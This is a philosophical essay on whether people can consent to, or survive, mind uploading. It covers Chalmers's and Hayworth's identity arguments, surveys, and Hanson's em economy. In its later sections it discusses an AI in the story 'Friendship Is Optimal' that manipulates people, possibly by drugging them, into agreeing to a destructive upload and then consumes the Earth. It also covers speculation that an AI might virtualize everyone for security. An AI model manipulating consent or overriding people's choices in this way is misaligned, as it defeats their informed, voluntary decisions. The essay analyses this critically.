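Emergency treatment is also limited to what cannot wait, and surgeons leave other decisions until the patient wakes. Uploading changes almost everything about a person's future at once, so ordinary consent to being saved probably does not cover it. A rescuer could reduce the problem by waking the upload as soon as possible, explaining what had happened, and letting it decide whether to continue. If rescuers could preserve the brain first, relatives would also have time to look for evidence of what the patient wanted.

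Technicians could also wait until the patient has died before scanning, as in one method that the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes. The scan would then not destroy a living body, but it would raise a different problem. Some countries presume that people agree to donate their organs unless they have registered an objection, and a government might propose the same rule for brain scans. Unlike a donated organ, however, a scan could produce someone with the dead person's memories, who would be exposed to everything a host can do. People's silence about organ donation is therefore little evidence of whether they would accept uploading.

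### Infants and people who lack capacity

Infants have never had wishes about uploading. Parents usually decide for them, within limits, and courts can intervene when a decision would do serious harm. For example, an adult Jehovah's Witness may refuse blood for herself, but courts regularly order transfusions for children whose parents refuse them. This leaves some room to upload an infant who would otherwise almost certainly die, but it doesn't support uploading healthy infants, who can grow up and decide for themselves. The uploaded mind would also have to develop as a child's does, or the infant would remain an infant permanently.

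Adults who have lost capacity are different because many once had views. Someone with advanced dementia may have written an advance refusal years earlier, and others should respect it as the doctor should have respected Malette's card. If there is nothing in writing, relatives can report what the person said and valued. An adult who has never had capacity needs an advocate and a judgement based on their own interests, not a planner's. Many people who cannot weigh a complicated choice can still show fear or resistance, and this should count against going ahead.

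In all these cases, someone else decides because the person cannot. This does not justify a government declaring people incapable because they refuse uploading, since then no refusal would count.

### Whether the requirement is absolute

Nozick treated rights as side constraints, or limits on how anyone may pursue a goal, however good. On a strict version of this view, nobody may upload one unwilling person even to prevent five other forced uploads. Nozick left open whether such constraints still hold when breaking one would prevent a catastrophe.

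The strict view is hardest to accept when a refusal endangers other people. Imagine a woman knows the code that would disarm a weapon about to kill a billion people. She won't reveal it, and only a destructive scan could recover it in time. A strict defender of consent must let the billion die. Threshold deontologists disagree, because they think rights normally hold even when breaking them would do more good, but give way once enough is at stake. They would permit the scan only if the number of lives saved reached the threshold and no gentler method would work.

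Critics complain that any value of T is arbitrary. If the threshold is a million lives, the woman's right holds when 999,999 lives are at stake but not when one more is added. Defenders can reply that the boundary is vague, like the one between a few grains of sand and a heap, and that a billion deaths are well beyond it.

It also matters whose lives go into m. Suppose the flash from *Diaspora* threatens a billion people, and 300 million of them refuse uploading. Rescuers can upload the other 700 million with their agreement. If the refusers have a 0.1 chance of surviving in their bodies, about 30 million of them would live. If forced uploading raises that chance to 0.24, the expected number rises to 72 million. The gain of 42 million lives is enormous, but it consists entirely of people who refused uploading. If one dying patient may refuse, it is hard to see why she loses that right when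 millions of others refuse too. A threshold deontologist might still count so many deaths as a catastrophe, particularly if the refusers have young children. But the threat of human extinction would not justify forcing all of them, because the volunteers could carry on the society, provided uploads are conscious.

The argument from security does concern harm to others, so a threshold could apply to it, but it is weak because it relies on treating everyone with a body as a threat. Bradley and Saad compare destroying an emulation because it might become dangerous to assassinating innocent scientists because someone could misuse their abilities. Uploading a whole population for security extends that reasoning to people with no dangerous abilities. A threshold deontologist should want evidence that a particular group is about to cause a disaster.

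Utilitarians have their own reasons to require consent. A rule utilitarian judges rules by what would happen if people generally followed them. If doctors could upload patients against their will, frightened people would avoid hospitals, and countries might go to war to avoid being uploaded. Requiring consent would also produce useful evidence, because volunteers would go first and others could see how their hosts treated them. People who stayed biological could still switch off a system that went wrong.

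The risk of error strengthens the case for a rule. If a wrongful forced upload does ten times as much harm as a justified one does good, an authority would have to be right in ten out of eleven cases, or about 91 percent, to break even. Governments that want control over their citizens are unlikely to be that careful. Critics of rule utilitarianism object that following a rule makes no sense when breaking it would clearly do more good. But the person who thinks forcing an upload is clearly justified may be the one who gains power from it.

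A sufficiently reliable AI would weaken this defence, since it might be right far more than 91 percent of the time. But nobody could confirm its accuracy from its record of forced uploads alone, because the uploads would remember being the original people whether or not those people had survived.

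## Whether the person survives uploading

Forced destructive uploading is mass killing if the uploads are not conscious, or if they are conscious but are not the people whose brains were scanned. Consciousness and identity are separate questions, so a hopeful answer to one does not settle the other.

### Consciousness in a simulated brain

Biological theorists of consciousness think only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a computer with the right organisation would be conscious too. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

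His main argument uses a "functional isomorph", a system in which every component of the brain has a computational counterpart with the same inputs and outputs. Suppose surgeons replace a patient's neurons with these counterparts one at a time. Her behaviour never changes, and she goes on saying that she is conscious. Her experience could do one of three things:

1. It vanishes when the surgeons replace one particular component.
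2. It fades over many replacements.
3. It stays as it was.

To test the first possibility, the surgeons could divide the crucial component into ten smaller parts and replace those in turn. Either her experience fades across the ten replacements, or replacing one part ends it suddenly, in which case they can divide that part and repeat the test. Someone who believes in sudden disappearance therefore has to say that replacing a single neuron, or something even smaller, can end all of a person's experience. If her experience fades instead, at some stage she will see in black and white but sincerely insist that colours are as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a conscious mind could be so wrong about its own experience, so he concludes that her experience would stay.

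However, real people can be badly out of touch with their own experience. Hayworth describes stroke patients with hemineglect, who lose the left side of their visual world and often don't notice. This makes fading easier to imagine, but hemineglect changes people's behavior, so a doctor can detect it. Chalmers's patient would pass every test a doctor could devise, and her experience would have to shrink while everything she said about it stayed the same. That is stranger than hemineglect, though Chalmers accepts that it is logically possible.

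His argument also assumes that engineers could build a functional isomorph. If neurons do something that no computer can calculate, they could not.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who replied to Chalmers in *Mind uploading: a philosophical counter-analysis* (2014), doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. In a conversation quoted by the blog post *consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013), he observes that a computer can simulate all the chemical reactions in photosynthesis without producing any sugar. A simulated brain might likewise lack consciousness.

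Another blog post, *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014), replies that simulated photosynthesis produces simulated sugar, but that minds evolved to produce bodily movement. A simulated mind connected to the right machinery would produce actual movement. This is a good reason to think an upload could do a mind's work, but it leaves open whether the upload would feel anything.

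Chalmers accepts that some properties don't carry over into a simulation, such as the wetness of a rainstorm. But a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer is only a matter of organisation. Pigliucci groups consciousness with sugar and wetness, but his comparison persuades only people who already think consciousness belongs there. The replacement argument at least gives a reason for grouping it with computing.

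An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) sets out Pigliucci's doubts as a formal argument. It says that making a conscious upload requires knowing how to build a functional isomorph, that we don't know what that takes, and that a conscious upload is therefore impossible. This conclusion is too strong, because something can be possible even if we don't know how to build it. The argument does support a weaker conclusion, that nobody can yet be confident a given program is an isomorph and not merely a model of one, which is still a problem for anyone planning to upload a billion people.

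The philosopher Wang Huaping argues that uploading fails whether or not the upload is conscious. On Wang's account, consciousness depends on energy-dissipating processes in a particular physical system, and copying the system's structure cannot move it elsewhere. If the upload is not conscious, its continued existence is pointless, and if it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me".

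### When the original is still there

Chalmers agrees with Wang that a conscious upload might be somebody else. He imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin with the same organisation and the same kinds of experience as him. If someone killed Chalmers, he would be dead even though the twin lived on.

He then considers Dave, whose brain technicians scanned yesterday without damaging it. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave still owns Dave's possessions and DigiDave does not, and the natural explanation is that BioDave is Dave. Chalmers builds an argument on this:

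1. In non-destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in non-destructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

Some philosophers would deny the second premise. They think a person survives as whoever is most closely continuous with them, which would be BioDave if he exists and DigiDave if he does not. But suppose two hospitals scan two patients in exactly the same way, and one hospital's machine fails to destroy the brain afterwards. On this view, only the patient whose brain was destroyed survives as an upload, even though nothing about the uploads themselves differs.

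Denying the first premise is harder. If DigiDave and BioDave are both Dave, then DigiDave is BioDave, but by now one of them may be hungry while the other is not.

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the case as fission. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a case in which surgeons put the two halves of a brain into different bodies. It would be odd to call both of the resulting people identical to the original, but Parfit thought the original could have what matters in survival twice over without being identical to either. In the same way, Dave might survive as both BioDave and DigiDave. But DigiDave would then seem to have as good a claim as BioDave to Dave's home and friends.

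### Replacing a brain in stages

Chalmers's second argument, by contrast, supports the view that the person survives. In it, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits every month for 100 months. Call the person after n months Daveₙ, so that Dave₀ is Dave before the first operation.

1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If that is true at every step, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
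3. So Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.

The second premise only applies the rule that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Someone who denies the first premise has to say that one of the operations killed Dave. If 1 percent seems like too much, the surgeons can replace one neuron at a time. People lose neurons all the time, so it is hard to believe that losing one could kill anybody.

A critic can reply that the same reasoning would prove that a man never goes bald, because losing one hair never makes him bald. Perhaps survival comes in degrees, and Dave dies a little with each operation. But the matter in everyone's brain is replaced over the years, so the critic has to explain why that doesn't gradually kill us too. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading.

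To extend the argument to destructive uploading, Chalmers speeds up the surgery. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once. It is not obvious why that should be different, so Dave should survive instant destructive uploading as well.

The final step is the easiest to resist. In the slow version, each new part works alongside the old ones before taking over from them, and Dave can stay conscious throughout. An instant replacement has no stages in which that could happen. Chalmers compares a ship whose owners replace its planks one by one with a duplicate built from scratch. Many people would say that only the first is still the same ship. He thinks this is the pessimist's best reply. Although he leans towards optimism, he would hesitate before undergoing destructive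 uploading.

Even if both the slow and the fast versions of the argument succeed, forced uploading of a whole population would probably have to rely on the fast one. Sandberg and Bostrom expect gradual replacement to be harder to engineer than taking a brain apart. A rescuer with a few days to save a billion people also could not use a process that takes 100 months per person.

Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that gradual uploading is not uploading at all, because it replaces the parts of one object rather than sending information from that object to another. Someone who replaces a sheet of paper bit by bit may still have the same sheet, but they haven't faxed it. On this view, even if a person would survive having their brain gradually replaced with silicon, that gives no reason to think they would survive a scan.

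This reply is strong when the new parts stay inside Dave's skull. But Chalmers describes a version in which tiny devices gradually replace the neurons and send their processing to a computer by radio, until all of Dave's thinking happens outside his body. Goldwater could say that the computer has become part of Dave. If so, a person can end up running on a computer without being copied there, although this wouldn't help someone whose brain had been frozen and sliced.

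### Whether a person is a pattern

Hayworth thinks that worries about the missing stages rest on a mistake. He points to an operation for deep aneurysms in which surgeons cool the brain to about 10°C and stop the blood flow for up to an hour, during which all communication between neurons stops. Hundreds of reports describe patients who went on to live high-functioning lives. Survival therefore doesn't require an unbroken stream of brain activity, unless those patients died and new people woke up in their places. But the patients kept their brains, so the operation is not evidence against the view that a person is a living brain.

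Hayworth defends the view that a person survives wherever the pattern of their mind continues by dividing the self into two. The "point-of-view self" is whatever someone is experiencing at the moment. The "memory self" is the store of memories, skills and habits of perception built up over a lifetime, which he locates mostly in the connections between neurons. He argues that little in the point-of-view self is unique to one person, since Ken's happiness is more like John's happiness than like Ken's sadness. People also can't reliably tell from their current experience what they have lost. A man who had a stroke while hiking alone could lose the ability to understand speech and not find out until his wife spoke to him at home. Hayworth concludes that the memory self makes someone a particular person, and that an upload would have it.

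Hayworth expects people to resist this, and he gives a thought experiment to show that their instincts are inconsistent. A researcher tells John that a machine will make a perfect copy of him, and that the researcher will then stick a pin into one of the two. John says it makes no difference which. After the copying, the researcher tells one of them, John A, that he will get the pin. John A is frightened, and the other, John B, is relieved. Hayworth concludes that evolution has given us an instinct to protect one body, which serves us well as long as there are no copies.

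John's answers may be less illogical than Hayworth thinks. Before the copying, John could not tell which of the two to worry about. Afterwards, John A knew that he would feel the pin and that John B would not. If the researcher proposed to kill John A instead, John B's existence would give him limited comfort, and a person facing a destructive scan is in the same position.

Goldwater argues that the pattern view commits its defenders to treating a mind as an abstract object, like a novel. In his view, a novel can exist in many copies at once, so a novelist whose manuscript burns has lost nothing essential if another copy exists. A painting is a single physical thing, and a painter whose canvas burns has lost it, however good the photographs are. Since only abstract objects can be transmitted as information, a mind can be uploaded only if it is like the novel, and every copy then has an equal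 claim to be the person.

According to Goldwater, this puts uploading in conflict with all the leading theories of personal identity, including the memory theory, which seems most favorable to it. Philosophers who say that a person goes where their memories go often imagine a brain transplant, which moves the physical brain, whereas uploading transmits only the information in it. Goldwater does not rule out that people could be abstract objects. Critics object that nobody can love an abstract object, and he answers that people love symphonies, which are also abstract objects.

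Hayworth accepts most of these consequences. He describes both parts of the self purely as information and agrees that one person could exist as several copies. He is less clear about when copies become different people, and says there is no real answer. *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory* treats this as the main flaw in uploading, more serious than any doubt about consciousness. If minds are only formal patterns, it is unclear how to tell one from another or how to identify a mind as the same one as before. Goldwater thinks the difficulty is no worse for minds than for other things. Readers can cope with the same puzzle about whether *Moby Dick* with one comma removed is still the same book.

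On the pattern view, survival also requires the scan to capture the right pattern. Hayworth believes a chemically preserved brain would keep that pattern. In 2010, however, he acknowledged that nobody had shown in open scientific journals that the methods cryonics organisations then used preserved neural circuits across a whole brain.

### What philosophers believe

The 2009 PhilPapers survey asked 931 professional philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. Chalmers reports that 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 percent that the person dies. The rest were undecided or gave another answer. Opinion followed the philosophers' theories of identity:

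| View of personal identity | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact | 33% | 47% |

Further-fact theorists think identity depends on something beyond physical and psychological continuity. The teletransporter delivers a living human brain, but an upload would also raise doubts about consciousness, so a philosopher who trusted the teletransporter could still refuse to be uploaded. Even among people who hold the theory most favourable to uploading, a third did not choose survival.

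Uploading a healthy person improves their chance of survival only if the planner is more than 99 percent sure that the upload would be the same person. Specialists who have studied the arguments for years are far from agreeing on this. Counting their opinions can't establish whether the person survives, but their disagreement makes such extreme confidence hard to defend.

### One bet for everyone

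Most medical risks affect each patient independently. If 100 patients each have a 30 percent chance of surviving an operation, about 30 will probably live. The chance that all of them die is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about three in ten quadrillion.

Even if every scan works, the uploads may not be the same people as the originals. A planner who is 30 percent confident that they are the same people faces a 70 percent chance that everyone dies. That chance is the same for 100 people as for a billion, because either everyone survives uploading or no one does.

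Uploading a population slowly doesn't help much either. Engineers who uploaded 1,000 people at a time could fix a faulty scanner between groups, but the last group would face the same risk as the first that even an accurate upload doesn't preserve the person.

Some people could survive uploading while others do not. If the intermediate stages matter, people who were uploaded gradually would survive and people who were scanned all at once would not. A society that used both methods would therefore be less likely to lose everyone, although using both would not help if survival required a living brain. Hayworth also suggests that science gives us only facts, and that each of us must decide what to identify as our "true self". If survival depends partly on that decision, the same kind of scan might preserve a person who identifies with their memories and end one who identifies with their body.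 This would make the risk less uniform, but it would also be a reason to ask each person before scanning them.

If only volunteers are uploaded, not everyone's life depends on whether people survive uploading. If a tenth of the population stays biological and uploading turns out to be death, that tenth is still alive. If uploading turns out to be survival, those people have lost some years of a better life, but they can still change their minds while they live, whereas a destructive scan can't be undone.

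This protection might not last. Chalmers predicts that gradual uploading, if it happens, will convince most people that it preserves them, and that the belief that it kills will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". He makes no such prediction about destructive uploading, but people whose uploaded friends and relatives behaved normally might well lose their doubts about that too, and more of those who stayed behind would then volunteer. But the uploads would behave normally whether or not the original people had survived, so everyone in a society could consent to uploading and die from it.

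### Why the uploads cannot tell us

In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) argues that an upload of him would say it was him, feel that it was him, and remember things only he could remember, but might still be someone else. He wants to preserve his "minimal self", the first-person point of view that makes certain experiences his. He thinks there is a definite answer to whether future experiences will be his, but that nobody knows what makes an experience his.

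Suppose that before the scan there is a 0.3 chance that the upload will be the same person. A successful upload will report that it survived whether or not it did, so the probability of hearing that report is 1 in both cases. After hearing it, the chance that the person survived is (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1), which is still 0.3, and more reports of the same kind would not change it.

Uploads' reports would still be useful for some purposes. If an upload could not remember its children, for example, that would be evidence of a bad scan. But uploads' reports of being conscious deserve less weight. A participant in one LessWrong discussion imagines programmers simplifying an upload step by step until all that remains is a tiny program that prints "I'm conscious". Consciousness disappears at some point in this process, but the output doesn't show when.

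Another exchange on LessWrong shows how people can agree about every observable fact and still disagree about survival. In *All of bokov's Comments + Replies*, the user bokov calls destructive uploads "murder and/or suicide". A user named Algon answers that being uploaded would be like going to sleep and waking up, while bokov thinks it would be like going to sleep and never waking. Another user, Shamash, then describes a man who learns that he is in a simulation that deletes and replaces him every midnight. He drinks heavily, expecting a copy to have the hangover, and wakes up hungover. Shamash thinks this makes the two descriptions equivalent. But the man who wakes up would remember drinking and feel ill whether he was the same man or a copy, so his hangover doesn't help distinguish the two descriptions either.

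### Leaving the question to an AI

A superhuman AI might be able to settle the question if people can't. The participant who suggested that a friendly AI might virtualize everyone for security was willing to let it decide whether doing so would kill them. A critic in the same discussion thought the builders should work out the answer first and then make sure the AI reached it too. The critic asked how they could test a method for making moral decisions without knowing the right decision. The first participant replied that people might not be able to answer the question before somebody built a dangerous AI. The participant acknowledged that an AI meant to be friendly could get the answer wrong and kill everyone, but said that any way of building one carried that risk.

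Another participant, who would trust a friendly AI's judgement over people's own, said that builders should judge an AI by its design. But the participant admitted that it is unclear how to produce a method for answering moral questions that deserves such trust. Builders normally check a method against known answers. In this case, they know that people survive sleep and surgery on a cooled brain, and that identical twins are two people. An AI that denied any of this would clearly be unreliable, but optimists and pessimists about uploading can both accept all of it, so passing the test would not show which of them the AI should believe.

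In a separate LessWrong discussion, the original poster feared that overconfident believers in the pattern view would shape a friendly AI's decisions. One commenter replied that any AI worthy of the name would recognise the danger and do nothing rash until it had more information. Another objected that it isn't easy to know whether an AI is worthy of the name before running it. The original poster wanted to rule out destructive uploading and prioritise connecting brains to computers, so that a biological mind could compare itself with its upload from the inside. One commenter called this sensible even for a committed believer in the pattern view.

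Such a connection could provide evidence that behaviour cannot. If the biological person found no experience on the other side, or only faint experience, that would be a strong reason to stop. But the connection would probably not settle whether the upload is the same person. Gäb imagines a cable that makes one person's brain mirror another's, so that both see the same flower in the same way, but there are still two people looking at it. The biological person could learn that the upload's experience was exactly like their own and still not know whether they would be the one having it after the scan.

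Inconsistent preferences would be a further difficulty for an AI that tried to give people what they want. A commenter on *a tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super agi on*, a LessWrong post, doubts that an AI can satisfy someone whose preferences and beliefs about a simulated self are inconsistent. Hayworth's John is an example, because before the copying he says it makes no difference which John gets hurt, and afterwards it matters to him very much. If the AI acted on his first view, it could destroy his body once it had copied him. His later view would rule this out, but he would hold it only after the copy existed.

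## When agreeing to be uploaded counts as consent

A signed form counts as consent to being uploaded only if the person was fit to decide, knew what they were agreeing to, and could have said no. A government could therefore collect a signed form from every citizen and still upload many of them without consent.

### The conditions of valid consent

Medical ethics and law use several lists of conditions for consent, which mostly come down to these four:

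1. Capacity: the person can understand the decision, weigh it up and communicate a choice.
2. Information: they know what the procedure does, what could go wrong, and what else they could do.
3. Voluntariness: nobody has obtained their agreement through force, threats, deception or manipulation.
4. A real option to refuse: saying no is something they could actually do.

No one can tell a volunteer whether the upload would be conscious or would be the same person. Volunteers can still give informed consent, just as patients can agree to try an experimental drug if the researchers admit that they don't know what it will do. But a company that promised "you will wake up in a computer" would be presenting an unsettled claim as fact. An honest company would also tell volunteers who will host the upload, whether the host may copy or edit it, and whether the upload can leave or end its own life.

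Consent covers only what the person agreed to. Someone who agrees to one upload hasn't agreed to a thousand copies, and someone who permits a brain scan hasn't permitted every use of the resulting file.

The fourth condition is the hardest to define. It could mean only that nobody will punish a refusal, or it could mean that a person who refuses still has an acceptable life ahead. A dying patient might have an option to refuse only in the weaker sense.

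### What surveys find

There is little research on what the public thinks of uploading. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) recruited 128 people through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. They spent about 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters, using clips from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. When asked on the site whether they would upload if their body were dying, 38 percent said yes. In an online survey of 82 people in 2020, just over a quarter said yes and almost twice as many said no.

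Thornton and colleagues conclude that the public has become more favourable, but these figures are weak evidence of that. The gap is about 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 because the samples are so small. The later participants had also just watched the two stories, and the study had no control group to show how much the stories affected them.

Their answers depended on details that a yes-or-no question leaves out. Given a choice between living forever and extending their lives by a fixed period they set themselves, 41 percent chose the extension and about a quarter wanted neither. Only 28 percent would accept surviving as a copy. Participants ranked mental abuse or torture as their top worry about uploading.

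The larger studies instead measured how people judge someone who uploads his mind. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants in total, including 268 Americans recruited online and 160 visitors to a library in Espoo, Finland. In the story these two groups read, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy them to a computer. His body falls limp and he wakes up inside the computer. Some library visitors read versions in which the destination was an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, but this made no clear difference to their opinion of him. Participants rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal". In both groups, people who valued moral purity condemned him more, and science fiction fans condemned him less.

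*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) reports a similar survey of 1,007 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval of the scientist was 4.58 among people who did not believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among believers.

The participants judged a man who experimented on himself, and approving of his choice is not the same as consenting to be uploaded. Someone could approve because they think people should decide what happens to their own bodies, and refuse to be uploaded for the same reason. In the story, the man also wakes up in the computer, so participants didn't have to consider a real volunteer's main worry, which is whether they would wake up at all. Thornton's participants did answer for themselves, but about an imagined procedure with no specified host or contract. A planner could use these surveys to estimate how many people might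 volunteer, but would still have to ask each person.

### A dying patient

Pain, sedatives and fear can reduce a dying patient's capacity to decide. Doctors already deal with this by assessing patients and by asking them while they can still think clearly. A patient with a slow illness could discuss uploading over several months and confirm the decision near the end.

The patient is more likely to be misinformed. In the earlier example, uploading gave a dying patient a 0.24 chance of survival. A doctor who told her only about the 0.8 chance of a working scan would make her prospects look more than three times as good as they are. Early patients would also be research subjects, who often assume that an experiment is designed to help them when its main purpose is to learn something.

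A patient who will probably die unless she is uploaded may feel that she has no choice. But surgeons accept consent from patients who will die without an operation, because the disease, not the surgeon, has limited their options. Her consent would be much less convincing if the hospital would stop treating her pain if she refused, or if the company offering the scan had bought up the only ordinary treatment.

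Many people who would accept uploading do not want to live forever. Some of Thornton's participants feared a "life sentence" with no option to die, so a patient might ask for only ten extra years. If the upload then wanted to go on living, the patient's earlier instruction could not justify deleting it, because the upload would be a competent person with its own wishes (if it were a person at all). If it wanted to stop after two years, the host should not make it continue for the other eight.

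### A worker who cannot compete with uploads

*The Age of Em* describes an economy that runs on uploads, which Hanson calls "ems", short for emulations. A 2016 review on Econlib estimates that only about 2 percent of the book concerns biological humans' lives. Their prospects follow from the book's account of wages.

Employers have to pay more when human workers are scarce because they cannot quickly make new ones. But anyone can copy a trained em and rent out the copy, and this is profitable as long as an em earns more than it costs to run. Competition therefore pushes wages down until, according to Econlib, they are close to the full cost of the hardware. In Hanson's main scenario, a typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human. Many are "spurs", copies that do one short task and then end or retire. The whole economy might double in size every month.

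Suppose it costs $2,000 a year to run an em and $15,000 a year to feed and house a biological worker. Once competition pushes the wage down to $2,000, the worker cannot live on it, but an upload of her could. Hanson expects biological people to live on investments instead. He writes that those who own parts of the em economy "could retain substantial wealth", while everyone else is "likely to starve".

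Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, thinks even this is too optimistic. He argues that if ems are much smarter than humans and want profit, they could trick or threaten humans into giving up their wealth. Humans would then probably die out, or at best survive on whatever the ems left them. Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that some people have always been much smarter than others, but the less smart have usually kept their wealth. He gives the example of today's retirees, who control a lot of money even though they tend to be physically, mentally and socially weaker than younger people.

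Hanson is right that cleverness alone has not usually let people take everything. But retirees have protections that biological humans might lack. Younger people expect to retire, and many love someone who has, so they have reasons to defend pensions. Ems would not expect to become biological again. The gap in ability between ems and humans would also be much larger than the gap between a clever person and an average one. Ems would have a reason to respect property, since their own savings would depend on the same laws, but they could write laws that protected only ems. Hanson thinks people should worry more that the age of em might last only a year or two, and that nobody knows what would come next.

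In this economy, a worker without investments might agree to be uploaded only to avoid starving. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. In her example, Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. Nobody stops her from leaving, but she would die in the desert, so she does not stay voluntarily. The worker is in much the same position.

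By this standard, the dying patient does not choose voluntarily either, and few people think surgeons should turn such patients away. The cases differ in who could have given the person a better alternative. The patient's doctor has no cure, but a government that taxed the em economy could pay the worker enough to live on. A charity clinic with no other way to help might do nothing wrong by uploading her at her request, since turning her away would leave her to starve. But the government could not use her signed request to show that she had wanted to give up her body.

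She also needs to know that uploading might not get her a job. An employer who can copy the best accountant in the country has little reason to run an upload of an average one. She could give up her body to escape unemployment and still not find work, and she would have to pay for the hardware she runs on.

### A far better arguer

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a story by a writer who uses the name Iceman, is about an AI that needs people's agreement to upload them and gets almost everyone's. A games company builds the AI, Celest-A.I., to run an online game based on *My Little Pony*. Its only goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It can do this best if people live inside the game, so it invents a form of uploading that destroys their bodies and turns them into ponies. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about fiction, the AI may not coerce anyone and must get a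 person's consent before uploading them, but the consent does not have to be informed, and saying the right words is enough.

The AI persuades David, who is lonely, by playing on his lack of success with women. Lars dislikes the ponies and is harder to convince. He gets drunk on a single virtual beer, and there are hints that the AI has injected alcohol into his blood to make him easier to manipulate. Once he is uploaded, the AI needs his permission again before it can alter his mind. He spends a miserable month as a pony and then asks the AI to make him enjoy being one. He demands to know why it didn't lead him to this conclusion sooner, then realises that it had used the miserable month to persuade him.

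Lars's first agreement is plainly invalid because he was drunk. David's is harder to judge, because he is sober and losing an argument to someone cleverer does not by itself make consent invalid. Patients often accept a doctor's reasoning that they could not have refuted. But a doctor has professional duties, her colleagues can give a second opinion, and she usually could not talk a patient into the opposite decision just as easily. If Celest-A.I. could get David to agree whether or not uploading was good for him, his agreement is no evidence that it was.

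One test for manipulation is whether the persuasion would still work if the person could see how it worked. If Celest-A.I. showed David sound evidence that uploads are happy, he could learn why it had chosen that evidence and still be convinced. He might feel differently if he learned that it had picked a topic to make him feel lonely. But a very capable AI could pass this test by saying only true things and leaving out the evidence against uploading. David would need an adviser about as capable as the AI, with no stake in his answer, and time away from both. A human friend would probably not be capable enough, and a second AI from the same company would not be independent.

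*MLP*, an essay on the franchise and its fans, reports that readers split fairly evenly between seeing the story as a utopia and seeing it as a horrifying dystopia. A typical reaction was that it would be hell, but better than the world today. Unlike David, these readers know how Celest-A.I. operates. If some of them would still accept its offer, their consent would be much better informed than his.

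Each person who accepts makes it harder for everyone else to stay behind, because the physical world becomes a worse place to live as people with essential jobs leave for the game. Eventually only one man remains. The AI never persuades him, and after he dies it turns the Earth into computing hardware.

### An outvoted minority

Suppose all 10 million people in a country vote in a referendum, and 90 percent vote to upload everybody. The government then knows that a million people object.

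A defender of the vote could point out that democracies often impose decisions on people who voted against them. They make the minority pay taxes, and some have conscripted unwilling people and sent them to die in wars. Conscription is the closest comparison because the stakes are similar. But states usually justify it by the need to defend everyone, many exempt conscientious objectors, and conscripts who survive go home afterwards.

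Majority rule is most useful when everyone has to live with the same result, such as which side of the road a country drives on. If nine million people vote to be uploaded, they can go ahead while the other million stay as they are. John Locke thought that members of a society were bound by its majority, but he also held that nobody can give a government more power over their life than they have themselves. Each person who votes yes can consent only to the scanning of their own brain, so the nine million cannot consent for the other million.

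The majority can still decide shared matters, such as how much public money to spend on servers. This gives it considerable power over the people who stay. It could close the hospitals, stop repairing the roads, and wait for the remaining million to agree to be uploaded.

### What a right to remain biological would need

The million would have a real option to refuse only if they had somewhere to live. Uploads would also want land, for power stations and data centres, and a fast-growing economy could give off enough heat to damage nearby farmland. Those who refused would need an area big enough for a working society. A village of 500 people cannot train its own surgeons or make its own antibiotics, so it would depend on uploads for both.

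Income might be surprisingly cheap to provide if people planned ahead. If the economy doubled every month and investments kept pace, $1,000 would grow to about $4 million in a year. Giving everyone a small stake before the boom could therefore support them for life, although land and food prices might also rise. Another method is to tax the new economy. The newsletter Import AI (2025) summarises an essay in which a tax on computing power helps pay for a very generous welfare system. Humanity later divides itself deliberately, and people can choose whether to merge with machines. The essay assumes that people have worked out how to make AI pursue good aims, so it doesn't answer Baum's worry that more powerful minds would take the money.

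That makes protection the hardest part. Uploads could outvote the biological population overnight by copying themselves, so a right that an ordinary majority could repeal would offer little protection. The right would also have to last a very long time from the uploads' point of view, since 30 years of supporting someone would feel like 30,000 years to an upload who thinks a thousand times faster than a human. Biological people would be safer if they kept some power of their own, such as control over part of the electricity supply, though uploads might see that as a threat.

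The sociologist Steve Fuller criticised Hanson's image of humans in something like wildlife sanctuaries as "trans-species paternalism". People in a sanctuary may be comfortable and free to refuse uploading, but their keepers make the decisions. The residents should at least be able to leave, including by choosing to upload later. Children born there would need the same choice when they grew up.

### Consensual extinction

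"Consensual extinction" is the term for what would happen if everyone on Earth freely agreed to be uploaded and the uploads turned out not to be conscious. The uploads would go on working, making jokes and insisting that they were happy, but they would experience nothing. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* says the biggest risk of replacing humans with uploads is that the uploads might not be conscious.

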